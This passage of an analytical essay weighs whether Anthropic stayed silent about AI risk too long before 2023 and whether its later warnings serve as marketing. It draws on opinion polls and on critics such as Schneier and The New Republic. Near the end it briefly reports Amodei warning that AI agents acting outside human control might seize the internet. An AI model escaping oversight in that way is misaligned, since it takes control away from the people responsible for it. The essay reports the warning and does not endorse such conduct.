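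Silence also protected the company's plans from criticism, as the reaction to the March statement shows. Some readers on the forum welcomed it and found the reasoning convincing. Others asked how Anthropic would sound an alarm in practice, and why the company thought it was safe to keep building larger models when it expected each one to surprise it.

In notes he last updated that April, the software designer Andy Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive. He complained that it did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom stood to gain by speeding up. He also thought it ignored "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more than AI with the wrong goals. This was a little unfair, because the statement did briefly mention intentional misuse. Four months after it was published, Amodei made misuse the centre of his Senate testimony.

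Matuschak also quoted a critic from Lightcone, an organisation that runs a forum for people worried about AI. The critic thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. If Anthropic had published its strategy in 2021, critics could have raised such concerns before it accepted $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried and before it trained Claude. The critics might not have changed either decision, but in 2023 they could only comment after the fact.

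### Would anyone have listened?

The best defense of Anthropic is that a warning in 2021 would have reached almost nobody. Opinion polls partly support this, though they also show that many Americans were already worried.

Monmouth University asked people in 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 per cent. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) includes other polls from before ChatGPT. In 2017, 50 per cent of respondents to a Morning Consult survey agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, while 31 per cent disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read out, so the 50 per cent figure may be too high. In a 2018 Brookings survey with a more neutral choice, 32 per cent called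 AI a threat to humans and 24 per cent said it was not.

Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, which is a milder question. Its results cover 2021 and 2022 much better. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the figures for those years, and Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports the jump that followed.

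| What Americans told pollsters | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments (Monmouth University) | 12% in 2015 | 35% in January 2023 |
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (Monmouth University) | 44% in 2015 | 55% in January 2023 |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good (Monmouth University) | 42% in 2015 | 41% in January 2023 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 |

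Concern about AI barely changed while Anthropic was quiet, then rose by 14 points in eight months. It rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so growing awareness of AI doesn't fully explain the change. Millions of people tried chatbots in those months, and prominent scientists and executives began issuing warnings. We can't tell from the polls which had more effect. If the warnings did raise concern, earlier ones might have done so too.

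In Monmouth's 2023 poll, people who had followed AI closely were about as worried for humanity as people who had heard little or nothing about it. This suggests that the fear did not depend on news coverage, and that many people would have been willing to believe a calm warning in 2021.

People might not have acted on their worry, though, because it was not very deep even in 2023. In April of that year, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, but that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more of them. In another poll from the same month on AI Impacts' list, 71 per cent said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Several more years of warnings had little visible effect on Pew's measure, which was 52 per cent again in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026).

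An essay from an unknown company in 2021 would therefore probably have drawn mild agreement and little action. That weakens the case that Anthropic's silence did much harm, but it doesn't remove the duty to warn, since the founders could not know in advance who would listen. An early warning might also have helped Anthropic in 2023, when it was asking officials to trust its forecasts. A dated public prediction from 2021 would have been better evidence of its foresight than an account it published after ChatGPT. The founders said they cared about credibility, and their silence may have reduced it.

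### Are the warnings marketing?

Other critics object that Anthropic's leaders have said too much since 2023. In October of that year, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that the people predicting doom seemed deeply invested in the idea that their creations had no limits. He thought a technology elite with enormous power over the public conversation was amplifying these predictions, and linked some of its members to effective altruism and Bankman-Fried.

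The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The essay is unlikely to have caused the deal, though the timing looks bad. Investors presumably need more than 17 days to agree on a deal of that size. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has accused AI leaders who make sweeping claims about lost jobs of having a "God complex". Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang has a commercial interest in a more cheerful message.

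Amodei answered the charge in a television interview quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He said he talked about possible remedies in every interview, and blamed social media for reducing his remarks to three-second clips that made them look like a stunt. His complaint about the clips is fair, but offering remedies doesn't prove that a warning is sincere, because advertisers also offer solutions to the problems they describe.

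The founders' earlier statements are better evidence. They wrote about AI accidents while at Google in 2016, and discussed a threat to humanity in March 2022, when they had no product to sell. People with less to gain have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). His departure suggests that people inside AI companies may find it hard to say what they think.

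None of this rules out a commercial motive for the timing or the emphasis. A sincere warning can still attract customers and shape the law. Some critics told Perrigo that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour big technology companies. Amodei replied that it was "just not true" that much of what Anthropic advocated would help them. In 2023 Anthropic was the smallest company at the frontier, so the fixed cost of mandatory testing would have burdened it more than Google. But it would have burdened a newcomer that had not yet trained a large model even more.

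Critics who think AI companies issue warnings to sell AI also have to explain why Anthropic said little about risk in 2021 and 2022. They can answer that it had nothing to sell until March 2023, when its warnings and its product came out together. That fits the dates, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic wrote that month that the world might have to forbid its technology, when calling it powerful would have been enough to advertise it.

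By 2026 Anthropic was speaking openly about AI risk. In June, Jack Clark and a colleague wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and Clark complained on television that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, 2026). Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.
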